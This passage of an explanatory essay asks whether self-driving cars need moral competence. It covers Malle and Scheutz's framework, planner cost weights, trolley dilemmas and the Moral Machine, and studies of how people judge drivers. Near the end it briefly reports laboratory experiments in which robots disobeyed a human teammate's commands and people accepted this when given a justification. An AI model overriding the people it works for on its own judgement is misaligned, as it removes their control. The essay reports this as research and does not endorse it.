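# Do self-driving cars need moral competence, and what would it require of their decision systems?

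## What moral competence is and how a self-driving car decides

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving within set conditions. Engineers call these the driving system, while regulators call them the automated driving system, or ADS. Human drivers follow norms, which are standards of conduct that a community expects its members to follow whether or not they are law. They also weigh dangers to strangers, foresee what others could blame them for, and answer for what they did. Doing so depends on moral competence, the set of abilities to know norms, judge and act by them, and explain or defend one's conduct. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether a driverless car needs any of these abilities itself, or whether the people who build and run it can have them on its behalf.

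In one ordinary case, a self-driving car is travelling on a two-lane road behind a cyclist who rides at 15 km/h (about 9 mph). The centre line is solid, so drivers may not normally cross it, and traffic is coming the other way. The driver behind has closed to within a few metres and is honking. The car can stay where it is, squeeze past the cyclist inside the lane, or wait for a gap and cross the line. None of these options has to kill anyone, but staying delays the people behind, squeezing past endangers the cyclist, and crossing breaks a traffic rule and risks a head-on crash.

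Experts do not agree about such cases. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers asked experts whether an automated car would, and should, follow a cyclist or overtake. Only one, the only expert with a background in automated vehicle law, said outright that the car should follow. Five described the human in the car taking control and overtaking. Another said that UK law permits passing a cyclist riding below 10 mph, and so expected the car to overtake.

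### Five elements of moral competence

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, base their account of moral competence in robots on the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another. They list five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgement (which they call "moral cognition and affect"), moral decision and action, and moral communication. They leave aside what "true" moral competence might be. They had social robots in mind, such as helpers in hospitals and homes, so each capacity has to be checked separately for how well it fits cars.

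On their account, human norm systems have three properties that make them awkward to program. Context determines which norms are active. People keep updating their norms by watching what others expect and punish. Norms also form a loose hierarchy, from concrete rules through general principles to abstract values, and the ranking shifts with the situation. Behind the cyclist, "do not cross a solid line" and "give cyclists plenty of room" are both concrete rules. "Do not hold people up for no reason" is higher and vaguer, and the value of not endangering others is above them all. A driver with norm sensitivity detects which of these apply and adjusts when they conflict or have exceptions.

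Moral vocabulary covers words for norms ("right of way"), violations ("reckless") and responses to violations ("sorry"). A car rarely needs to say such words, but its software needs an internal way to mark a manoeuvre as prohibited and not merely unusual. In a later version of the account, *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz treat norms and vocabulary as the two constituents of moral competence and the other elements as three activities built on them. They add that vocabulary mainly serves communication, so it is probably the least pressing element for a machine that barely talks.

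Moral judgement works at two levels. The simpler one is noticing that something breaks a norm, such as the driver behind following too closely. The harder one is assigning blame, which depends on who caused what, what they intended, and what they should and could have done instead. If the impatient driver swings out and clips the cyclist, a full judgement would include whether the car's own hesitation contributed. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, so a car's lack of emotion does not by itself make it a worse judge.

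They say moral action requires what they call reasoned choice. The agent represents the problem and its options, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses a course that it can still revise. This is ordinary decision making guided and constrained by norms. Imitating behaviour that follows norms does not qualify. In the scene, the car would estimate the gaps in the oncoming traffic, decide to wait, and reconsider when the road clears.

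Communication is the element of moral competence through which people regulate each other. People expect someone who breaks a rule intentionally to give reasons that justify it, and someone who does so by accident to give causes that excuse it. If the car crossed the solid line on purpose, the justification would be that the road was clear and the cyclist was very slow. If it drifted across, the explanation might be a sensor fault, and people would then ask what could have prevented it. On the road, a car can communicate only through its indicators, brake lights, lane position and messages on the passenger's screen. Any fuller explanation has to come later, from its records and from the company.

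An agent can have some of these elements without the others, and to varying degrees. For example, young children detect many norm violations long before they can build norms into their own plans. So asking whether a self-driving car needs moral competence means asking which elements it needs and how much of each.

### Agency, competence and acceptable behaviour

Moral agency, as distinct from moral competence, is the status of an agent that can itself be morally responsible for what it does. Malle and Scheutz separate the two because the usual definitions of a moral agent conflate a capacity to decide, a grasp of norms, and whatever makes it fair for others to judge the agent. The last of these is contested, and *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* examines claims that it requires consciousness, rationality or free will. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism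 in the age of Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for AI in general. They define competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to make fitting judgments in context. Agency also requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility.

A machine can also behave acceptably without any moral competence. A car whose software treats every solid line as a wall would wait behind a cyclist, and an onlooker might call it considerate. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) considers a similar case in which the obstacle is a broken-down car, with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. Strict obedience could mean waiting for hours. A human driver would wait a while, check that the opposite lane was empty, and cross the line. The software would absurdly keep waiting,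 because nothing in it represents what the line is for.

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew this distinction for language models in *Nature* in 2026. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on a given occasion. Freire and colleagues explain that we often attribute people's performance to their competence. Inferring competence from a language model's good answers is unsafe, because the model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

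Their remedy is to vary the case, because some changes should alter the answer and others should not. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if it is done to keep a surprise party secret, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. Language models can fail this sort of test badly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found that rewording alone shifted the models' verdict rates by up to 99 percentage points. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues, however, that other reports of weak moral reasoning overstate their evidence.

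A system is reason-responsive if its behaviour changes when the morally relevant reasons change. A self-driving car should leave a cyclist more room if the cyclist is a wobbling child, but the colour of the bicycle should make no difference. An engineer can test for this by observing the car's behaviour, without settling whether the car understands anything.

Haas and colleagues argue that competence matters even when behaviour is good, because it is likely to be the best evidence that good performance will hold up at scale. For cars, distance driven is a rival kind of evidence. Waymo, a robotaxi company, gives its total in the title of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Miles are strong evidence about situations that come up often, but weaker evidence about a situation that comes up once.

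### From sensors to steering

No part of a car's software is named after any of the five elements, so finding where they could enter requires following the software from the sensors to the wheels. In the classical design, engineers split the work into modules that run in sequence. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the modules as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

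Self-driving cars combine sensors with different weaknesses. Cameras capture colour and texture, lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light, and radar measures distance and speed even in bad weather. Perception software turns these signals into lanes and objects. The output for an object is typically just a box with a label, as Kapse notes, and the context of the scene is lost. This loss matters morally as well as technically, because a planner that receives only a box marked "cyclist" cannot take into account that the rider is a child, or is glancing over one shoulder before turning.

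The prediction stage forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Here it forecasts that a cyclist will carry on at 15 km/h, perhaps swerving round a drain, and that a line of oncoming cars will keep approaching. The planner, which chooses the car's next path and speed, then has to find a way through.

One common method, which *RACP* (2024) uses, generates many candidate paths and eliminates most of them. The planner works in coordinates that follow the road, with one axis along the lane and one across it. It picks a range of end states along the lane (hold the current speed, speed up, yield) and across it (keep to the lane, nudge sideways, change lanes). Each combination gives a path. The planner throws out paths that break a fixed constraint and scores the rest with a cost function, a formula under which the lowest total wins. If 𝒯 is the set of remaining paths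 and J(τ) is the cost of path τ, the choice is

τ* = arg min J(τ), for τ in 𝒯.

*Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) writes out such a formula. The planner first compares every path with the predicted positions of obstacles, moment by moment, and discards any path that overlaps one. The others receive the score

C = k_lat C_lat + k_lon C_lon + k_obs s_obs.

C_lat adds up penalties for sideways motion, such as abrupt acceleration. C_lon does the same for motion along the road and also includes the time the manoeuvre takes. The last term concerns obstacles. Each k is a weight that sets how much its term matters relative to the others.

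The weights determine whether the car overtakes the cyclist, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Staying behind the cyclist carries a penalty of 5, all for lost time. Overtaking carries a penalty of 1 for time, 2 for the extra acceleration and swerving, and w for crossing the solid line. While oncoming cars fill the other lane, the collision check rules out overtaking before the options are scored. Once the lane is clear, overtaking has a total penalty of 3 + w, so the car crosses the line if w is below 2 and stays behind the cyclist if w is above 2. An engineer could instead make the line a fixed constraint, and then the car would never cross it, however long it waited.

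So whoever chooses w decides how much delay justifies crossing a solid line, months earlier and without having seen this road or this cyclist. The impatient driver behind affects the decision only if somebody wrote a term for other people's delay. Engineers can also rank rules instead of weighting them. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks staying inside a solid line above staying inside a dashed one, and relaxes lower-ranked rules first when it cannot satisfy them all.

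Control, the last module, turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data, so the car can change its plan from waiting to passing.

### Models trained end to end

In modular systems, engineers cannot write rules for every odd situation, and a mistake early in the chain, such as a misread traffic light, spreads to everything after it. The alternative is to train one neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. ALVINN, a small network from 1989, steered a vehicle this way using camera and laser images. The main difference today is the amount of training data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in 2024.

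They describe training in two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to predict how human drivers steered and used the pedals. It absorbs "the implicit conventions embedded in human driving", including how people merge and give way. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for keeping safe margins, driving smoothly and obeying the law.

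After the first phase alone, a network would do roughly what drivers in its data did behind cyclists. If they crossed solid lines on quiet roads, it would tend to cross too, and if they passed too close, it might learn that as well. No engineer could find w by inspecting the software. By Malle and Scheutz's standard, such copying falls short of moral action, even if it looks courteous. The second phase brings explicit priorities back in, since someone has to design the rewards, but those priorities shape the network during training and do not appear in a formula that the car uses while driving.

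In practice the contrast is less sharp. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, because most such systems keep much of their internal structure and differ mainly in training all of it towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses the sensor data and a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths. Waymo says a separate onboard layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

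Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems can be safe enough. Waymo competes with them and has an interest in stressing the difference, which Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds smaller than the companies' rivalry suggests. In the cyclist scene, a mixed design can hold the norm about solid lines in both the learned model and the checking layer. The model may propose crossing the line, as people do, and the checking layer may reject it.

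### Operating domains and driving without a human fallback

Every driving system is designed for certain roads, weather and speeds, which are called its operating domain. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that when Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, it started inside a mapped boundary and widened the area as results came in. A limited domain makes the moral problem smaller too. Malle and Scheutz thought that the norm-handling abilities they describe were within reach of AI, especially for "a manageable set of contexts and norms", and gave home care for the elderly as an example. City driving is harder to restrict, because a company can keep its taxis off mountain roads and out of snow but not away from cyclists and people in a hurry.

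Whether a person can step in also matters. Many cars on sale can do nearly all the driving on a trip while the human at the wheel watches the road and remains responsible. That driver supplies whatever moral competence the software lacks. Most of the experts who imagined a human overtaking the cyclist relied on this arrangement, in which the car obeys the rule and the person decides when to break it. Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin began in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff who could intervene.

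Without a human fallback, the software has to complete or abandon every manoeuvre by itself. Waymo argues that only this kind of driving exposes situations that people "might unconsciously smooth over". The company is promoting its own approach, but the cyclist example supports its argument. A supervising driver takes the wheel, passes the cyclist, and hands control back, and the record may show only a brief intervention. With no driver, the car stays behind the cyclist until the software or someone at the company decides what it may do.

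### Three answers

The agency claim is that the car must be a moral agent. On this view, a car that brushes past the cyclist has itself done wrong and is at least partly to blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend a weaker claim in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They argue that some AI systems can be morally responsible for their conduct in an important everyday sense, and they include self-driving cars among their examples of AI systems. Showing that AI systems can be morally responsible does not show that self-driving cars must be, which is what the agency claim requires.

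The functional claim is weaker. It holds that the car needs working counterparts of some moral abilities while it drives, and that it can have them without being a moral agent. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) take this view in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, a paper from Scheutz's laboratory. They write that self-driving cars should behave within the social and moral expectations of other drivers, which they think means looking at the car's own driving from other people's point of view. Behind the cyclist, the car would have to register that a wobble calls for more room and that an empty road affects whether it should cross the solid line. People would still be answerable if the car got this wrong.

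According to the design-only claim, the people who design and run the car need moral competence, and the car needs only to be safe and lawful. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) asks whether a car has morals of its own or those of its creators. Under the design-only claim, it has those of its creators. Engineers and lawyers would decide in advance whether a car may ever cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, how high to set w, and which roads to serve. The one expert who wanted the car to stay behind the cyclist argued similarly that developers should keep programming cars to follow the traffic rules.

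The functional and design-only claims can both fit the same driving behaviour. If a planner has a sensible w and a term that widens the gap when a cyclist wobbles, a defender of the functional claim will see a moral ability, while a defender of the design-only claim will see a judgement the engineer made in advance. They disagree about what the car must do in a case that no engineer foresaw. The functional claim requires the car to work out for itself which considerations now matter, whereas the design-only claim requires it only to slow down, stay behind the cyclist and leave the decision to a person.

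## Why driving may call for moral competence

One argument for building moral abilities into self-driving cars starts from situations that no engineer foresaw. Three others start from crashes that nobody can prevent, ordinary driving, and the way road users depend on one another. Writers often treat the four as one, but the arguments lead to different conclusions, and one of them requires very little of the car itself.

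### Cases the designers did not foresee

Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, makes this argument about robots in general, with a self-driving car as one of his two main examples. It goes roughly like this:

1. Robots act in an "open" world, where things turn up that their designers could not anticipate.
2. The precautions that designers build in protect people only in the situations the designers considered.
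3. In some of the remaining situations, anything the robot does can harm someone, and so can doing nothing.
4. So the robot must be able to recognise such situations itself, and to weigh norms and values in them.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Scheutz borrows two terms from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, such as obstacle avoidance. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical information in a situation and use it to decide what to do. Scheutz thinks implicit agents already hurt people. In one of his examples, a warehouse robot detects a worker about to dash past and stops abruptly as a precaution, which causes the worker to run into it and get hurt. A car that braked hard for every pedestrian near the kerb would similarly endanger the traffic behind it.

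Designers could try to patch such failures as they appear, and Scheutz works through the patches in turn. Suppose a robot's rule is to do A in situation S, and A turns out to be wrong there. The designers add a list of forbidden actions. Now the robot may do nothing, which can be just as bad, so they put doing nothing on the list as well and tell the robot to take the best action still allowed. If Perm(S) is the set of permissible actions in S and U(A) is the usefulness of action A, the rule is

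A* = arg max U(A), for A in Perm(S).

This works unless every action is on the list, in which case Perm(S) is empty and the rule selects no action. Choosing the most useful action overall then helps only if U already reflects how serious each wrong is, so the designers have to put moral values into U, alongside factors like energy and time.

Scheutz imagines a robot that can either carry a badly wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. Changing only the energy costs can change which option it chooses, even though its moral values stay the same. He thinks energy costs should never decide that choice. The weights in a car's cost function have the same weakness, since a penalty for lost time that makes sense behind a cyclist may be absurd when a passenger is having a heart attack. Ranking safety above everything else would not solve the problem, because every journey carries some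 risk and a car that accepted no risk to save time would never drive anywhere.

The best objection is that the open world is a problem for moral reasoning too, because designers cannot test how a car will reason in a situation they cannot foresee. Scheutz grants that designers have even less control over a robot that learns, and that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) makes the similar point that something entirely new may confuse a car that learns. Someone who holds the design-only claim would rather have the car slow down, stop and call a person, which engineers can build it to do without knowing what the situation will be.

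Scheutz's example of a warehouse robot suggests a reply, because the robot did stop. A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. To stop well, it has to notice that something unusual is happening and work out whom it would endanger or obstruct by standing still. Scheutz puts detecting morally charged situations first on his list of open research questions.

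So the argument supports the functional claim, though for fewer abilities than Scheutz wanted. It shows that the car needs to recognise when people's interests are at stake in a way its ordinary rules do not cover, and to choose a tolerable fallback, but not that it must resolve the conflict by itself. The argument does not support the agency claim either. Scheutz asks only for what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, which ranks below a full ethical agent with consciousness and free will.

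### Crashes that nobody can avoid

In Scheutz's car example, a boy runs into the road after his ball, and braking alone will not save him. The car could veer into a parked car, but someone is sitting in it. This is a version of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot made famous in 1967. In Foot's case, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track with one person on it. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and added a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In one study, about 90% of people thought it permissible to flip the switch, and about 10% thought it permissible to push the man. Philosophers still argue about what justifies the difference.

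Applied to cars, the argument is:

1. Self-driving cars will sometimes crash, however well they drive.
2. In some of those crashes, the car can still affect who gets hurt.
3. Deciding who gets hurt takes moral judgement.
4. So the car needs moral judgement.

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* that better cars will make crashes less common without eliminating them. Some enthusiasts reject the first premise because they expect automation to end crashes, but a child can always step out from behind a parked van. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez cite the engineer Noah Goodall's list of reasons why crashes may persist even on roads without human drivers.

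A more moderate objection is that real dilemmas are too rare to matter much. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, agrees that they are rare but defends trolley cases as a way to "stress-test" assumptions. Trolley cases make people say whether the number of lives at stake matters, and whether killing is worse than letting die. I think Lin is right that a rare case can expose a bad principle, but that doesn't mean designers should spend much of their time on such cases.

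#### What the Moral Machine measured

If cars must make these choices, one way to find out how they should is to ask the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) did so in *The Moral Machine experiment*, using a website in ten languages on which millions of people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car would kill someone whether it stayed on course or swerved. In a typical one, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill two men, a girl and a boy who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill three elderly people and a man who are crossing on green.

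The scenarios varied who would die, so that the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic mattered. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, list the nine resulting preferences from strongest to weakest. People preferred to spare:

- humans over animals
- more lives over fewer
- the young over the elderly
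- people obeying the law over people breaking it
- people of high social status over those of low status
- people of healthy weight over overweight people
- women over men
- pedestrians over passengers

The ninth and weakest preference was for the car to stay on course instead of swerving. Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. Western respondents more strongly preferred saving the larger group, and MIT News reported that the preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

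*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* could use only 51,122 of the 1.3 million respondents in its dataset, because its analysis required people who had judged all 13 scenarios.

#### What the car cannot know

Trolley cases leave out uncertainty, which is a problem for the second premise. According to Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, the philosopher Geoff Keeling gives four conditions for a trolley case involving cars: the car must choose between two actions, the outcome of each action is known, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action satisfies every party. The second condition fails on a road because the outcomes are not known in advance.

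Roff explains why with a model that she expected many self-driving cars to use, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The car never observes the full state of the world. It has a belief, which is a set of probabilities over possible states, for instance that the shape ahead is a child, a dog or a bin bag. A policy π assigns an action to every belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

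π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Each action changes what the car will observe next, so it makes a long sequence of small choices and no single fatal one. Companies have since moved towards large trained networks, but those work from incomplete sensor data as well.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, adds that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. If so, a planner cannot use most of the preferences on the Moral Machine's list, whether or not they are morally sound. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though the article is part of his doctoral research.

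The better choice in the dilemma depends on risks that are hard to estimate. Suppose that braking leaves a 30% chance of killing the boy, while swerving carries a 10% chance of killing the person in the parked car. Swerving looks better, but the 10% depends on how the tyres grip and on whether anyone is standing behind the parked car. If the true figure is 40%, braking is better. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default, because swerving adds risks that the car cannot control or estimate well. Some of the public seem to agree. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this gave the best overall outcome.

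Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on these dilemmas Hölzer reviews, defend trolley cases against this objection. They say the moral issue is not how likely a crash is to kill someone, and that thought experiments have to leave out such details to isolate the principle. Hölzer replies that they later advise regulators in the same book that "probabilities matter". I find this reply persuasive, because how much risk one may impose on a bystander to reduce a bigger risk to someone else is itself a moral question, and it does not arise when every outcome is certain.

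Bergmann and colleagues reply more convincingly that "just brake" is also an ethical position. It resembles the old doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and it would sometimes let five people die where a swerve would have killed one. They are right, but a designer can take that position once, for every car, after careful thought.

#### Whether polls can settle it

A poll measures only what people think, which Roff points out may differ from what they ought to do. The Moral Machine was also flawed as a poll because it made people choose a side. Hölzer describes a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, which also let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally. The share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted equal treatment regardless of age. However, 53.1% still preferred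 to spare those who had followed the rules.

The result for numbers of lives is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair cite the same study as showing that 81.6% would still save the larger group and 17.9% would treat the groups equally. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses much of the support for what it calls perhaps its most important finding.

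Most researchers who run such studies do not want cars simply to follow the results. *How does the method change what we measure?* says that the studies are meant to inform the debate, not to provide a blueprint. Bergmann and colleagues put 189 people in a virtual-reality car with four seconds to choose a lane, and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. The researchers also leave it to ethical theory to say what should follow. Savulescu and colleagues propose that a policy gains support when it fits both serious moral theories and public preferences, once researchers have screened out biases from those preferences. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, the public is split on whether age should matter, as are Kantians and utilitarians, so they appeal to the right not to suffer discrimination and conclude that the car should ignore age.

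All of this is advice to people who write rules for cars. Lin himself says that programmers "do have the time to get it right" and therefore bear more responsibility than a driver who has to react in an instant. The argument from unavoidable crashes shows that somebody has to exercise moral judgement, but not that the car does, so it supports neither the agency claim nor the functional claim. Bergmann and colleagues ask only that cars approximate the behaviour of a proper moral agent, and a well-chosen fixed rule might do that. The car still has to estimate risks, and algorithms that distribute harm may need very good estimates, but estimating risk is not in itself a moral ability.

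### Everyday driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues discuss, thinks trolley cases distract from situations such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Nobody has to die in these. They still involve trade-offs between safety, mobility, efficiency and the environment, and the car meets them all day long. The argument runs:

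1. How fast a car drives, how closely it passes and when it yields all affect who bears risk and who bears delay.
2. Whether a given division of risk and delay is acceptable is partly a moral matter, and it depends on details of the situation.
3. While the car is driving, only the car has those details.
4. So the car must respond to them in the way that morality requires.

Each manoeuvre changes the risk only slightly, but the changes add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 passes 50 cyclists a day, or about 18 million a year in total. If a generous gap carries a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting the cyclist and a tighter gap carries twice that, the fleet will hit about two cyclists a year with the generous gap and about four with the tighter one. The tighter gap also gets passengers to their destinations a little sooner. No single pass looks like a moral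 decision, yet the setting has moved risk from one group of people to another. Hölzer warns that total crash figures may not reveal such a shift, because a fleet can have fewer crashes overall while exposing pedestrians and cyclists to more of the danger.

Low-stakes driving decisions can also lead to dangerous situations. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, said in the university's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* that accidents often start with small choices, such as rolling through a stop sign.

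#### A question for politics

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues raise what seems to me the most serious objection. They agree that these trade-offs matter, but deny that they are moral questions for the car, or even for an individual engineer. In their account, a question is moral when a person asks "what shall I do?" about other people's interests, as when a driver weighs safety against speed. It is political when a community asks "what shall we do?" about its shared ends, as when a legislature decides how all cars should weigh safety against speed. They argue that treating cars as moral agents "leads us astray from good decision-making". On this view, regulation should set the gap for cyclists.

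I agree with them about who should set the general policy. But to apply a regulation that requires a gap of 1.5 metres, and more where the rider is vulnerable, the car's decision system has to recognise that a rider is seven years old, or wobbling under a heavy bag, and treat that as a reason to leave more room. A planner that gives every cyclist the same gap will comply with the wording of such a policy without fulfilling its purpose.

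Of the four arguments, the one from everyday driving best supports the functional claim, because everyday driving constantly calls for reason-responsiveness. The argument does not support the agency claim, since a car can give a wobbling child more room without being responsible for anything. A defender of the design-only claim can still say that engineers should list the relevant details in advance, and they probably can for common ones like wobbling. The disagreement is about how long that list would have to be.

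#### Character, rules and outcomes

*Moral Complexity in Traffic*, by Cecchini and Dubljević, develops the Agent-Deed-Consequences (ADC) model for driving systems. The model is an account by Dubljević and his colleagues of how people judge conduct. According to the model, a moral judgement combines evaluations of the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver's action complies with the rules, and the outcome. These evaluations match the concerns of virtue ethics (character), deontology (duties and rules) and consequentialism (results). An ambulance driver who drives carefully and saves the patient does well on all three. Judgement is harder when the evaluations conflict, as when a drug dealer carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital and the child dies anyway.

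In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) ran the first test of the model in traffic. They recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, expecting them to have firm views about moral theory, and analysed 274 responses. Each participant read one version of each of two short stories. The first story had eight versions, in which a caring or abusive parent who is late for the school run meets a yellow light and either stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses school after a minor collision. The second story had the same structure, with a man driving his mother's cat to the vet. Participants rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

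All three factors affected the ratings, with rule-following explaining about 10% of the variation, character about 5% and outcome about 4%. Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The factors also interacted. Good drivers who obeyed the rule averaged 7.8, bad drivers who obeyed it 4.7, good drivers who broke it 4.6 and bad drivers who broke it 2.9. Participants' preferred moral theory made no detectable difference to how they weighed the factors. NC State quoted Dubljević as calling the results "consistent across the board" and saying the findings could be generalised.

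There are reasons to be more cautious. The model explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings of the cat story, against 49% for the school run, so most of the evidence comes from the school run. The drivers in the stories were also human. Finally, participants knew how each trip ended, whereas a car has to choose before the outcome is known, and people tend to judge the same risky choice more harshly when it ends badly.

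In the group's follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave slightly adapted versions of the stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read them as text, and the rest watched computer-generated clips. They also showed clips of five stories to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. Character now had the largest effect for both ethicists and students, and was worth 2.39 points for the ethicists.

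| Effect on ethicists' ratings (points out of 10) | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated rule-breakers above rule-followers, whereas philosophers had done the opposite a year earlier with nearly the same text. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a minor breach of convention. The students, who only watched, preferred rule-followers by about 0.9 points. As in the earlier study, moral theory made no clear difference to how people weighed the three factors.

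The finding about character is hard to apply to cars. The stories established character through behaviour unrelated to driving, such as cruelty to a stray dog, and a car does nothing comparable. Cecchini and colleagues propose that driving style could stand in for character, since people may read hard acceleration as aggression and a pause at a junction as courtesy. That is plausible, but their studies did not test it. I take from this work that people care about more than crashes and traffic law when they judge driving, but I would not yet use its numbers to set the weights in a planner. Pflanzer and colleagues write that driving systems should act as "moral agents", but they go on to describe recognising the morally relevant factors, which is the functional claim.

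### Trust and coordination

The last argument is about coordinating with other people. Norms tell us what to do, let us predict what others will do, and settle who goes first, a point that *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* takes from Malle and his colleagues. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians rely on this constantly. If people can share the road only with partners who follow the norms they expect, a self-driving car that drives among them needs to follow those norms too, including the unwritten ones. Hölzer expects human drivers and automated cars to mix for decades, and thinks the urgent problem for engineers is how a car can operate "safely and fluently" among people.

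One can object that predictability does not require moral competence, since trams are extremely predictable and nobody thinks they understand norms. Trust may require more than software can provide. Trusting a friend differs from relying on a bridge because we feel betrayed if the friend lets us down. If this kind of trust requires someone who can answer for what they did, software cannot earn it by following norms, however well it does so. Describing a car as morally competent might even encourage people to rely on it more than they should. Hölzer mentions that China told carmakers to stop advertising driver-assistance systems as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" after a fatal crash.

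The tram comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tram runs on rails and everyone else can learn where it will be and keep clear. A car has to share space with drivers who react to what it does. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, an oncoming driver may pull in and wait, expecting the self-driving car to come through. If the self-driving car also waits, because its rules require it to give way, both are stuck, and the human driver may lose patience and pull out just as the other car starts to move. To be predictable to people, the car has to do what they expect, which sometimes means making an exception to the rules.

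People can also accept a machine that departs from rules or instructions. Scheutz reports experiments from his own laboratory in which robots disobeyed a human teammate's commands to serve the team's goal. People accepted this as long as the robot justified it. A car can't explain itself on the spot as a talking robot can, so its reasons have to be fairly obvious from how it drives.

The coordination part of this argument therefore supports the functional claim, specifically that the car must be sensitive to norms. It doesn't show that the car must judge blame or who deserves what. The trust part would support the agency claim only if people had to trust the car itself, but robotaxi passengers can rely on the car and direct their trust, or their anger, at the company that operates it.

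## Why moral judgement may belong to designers rather than cars

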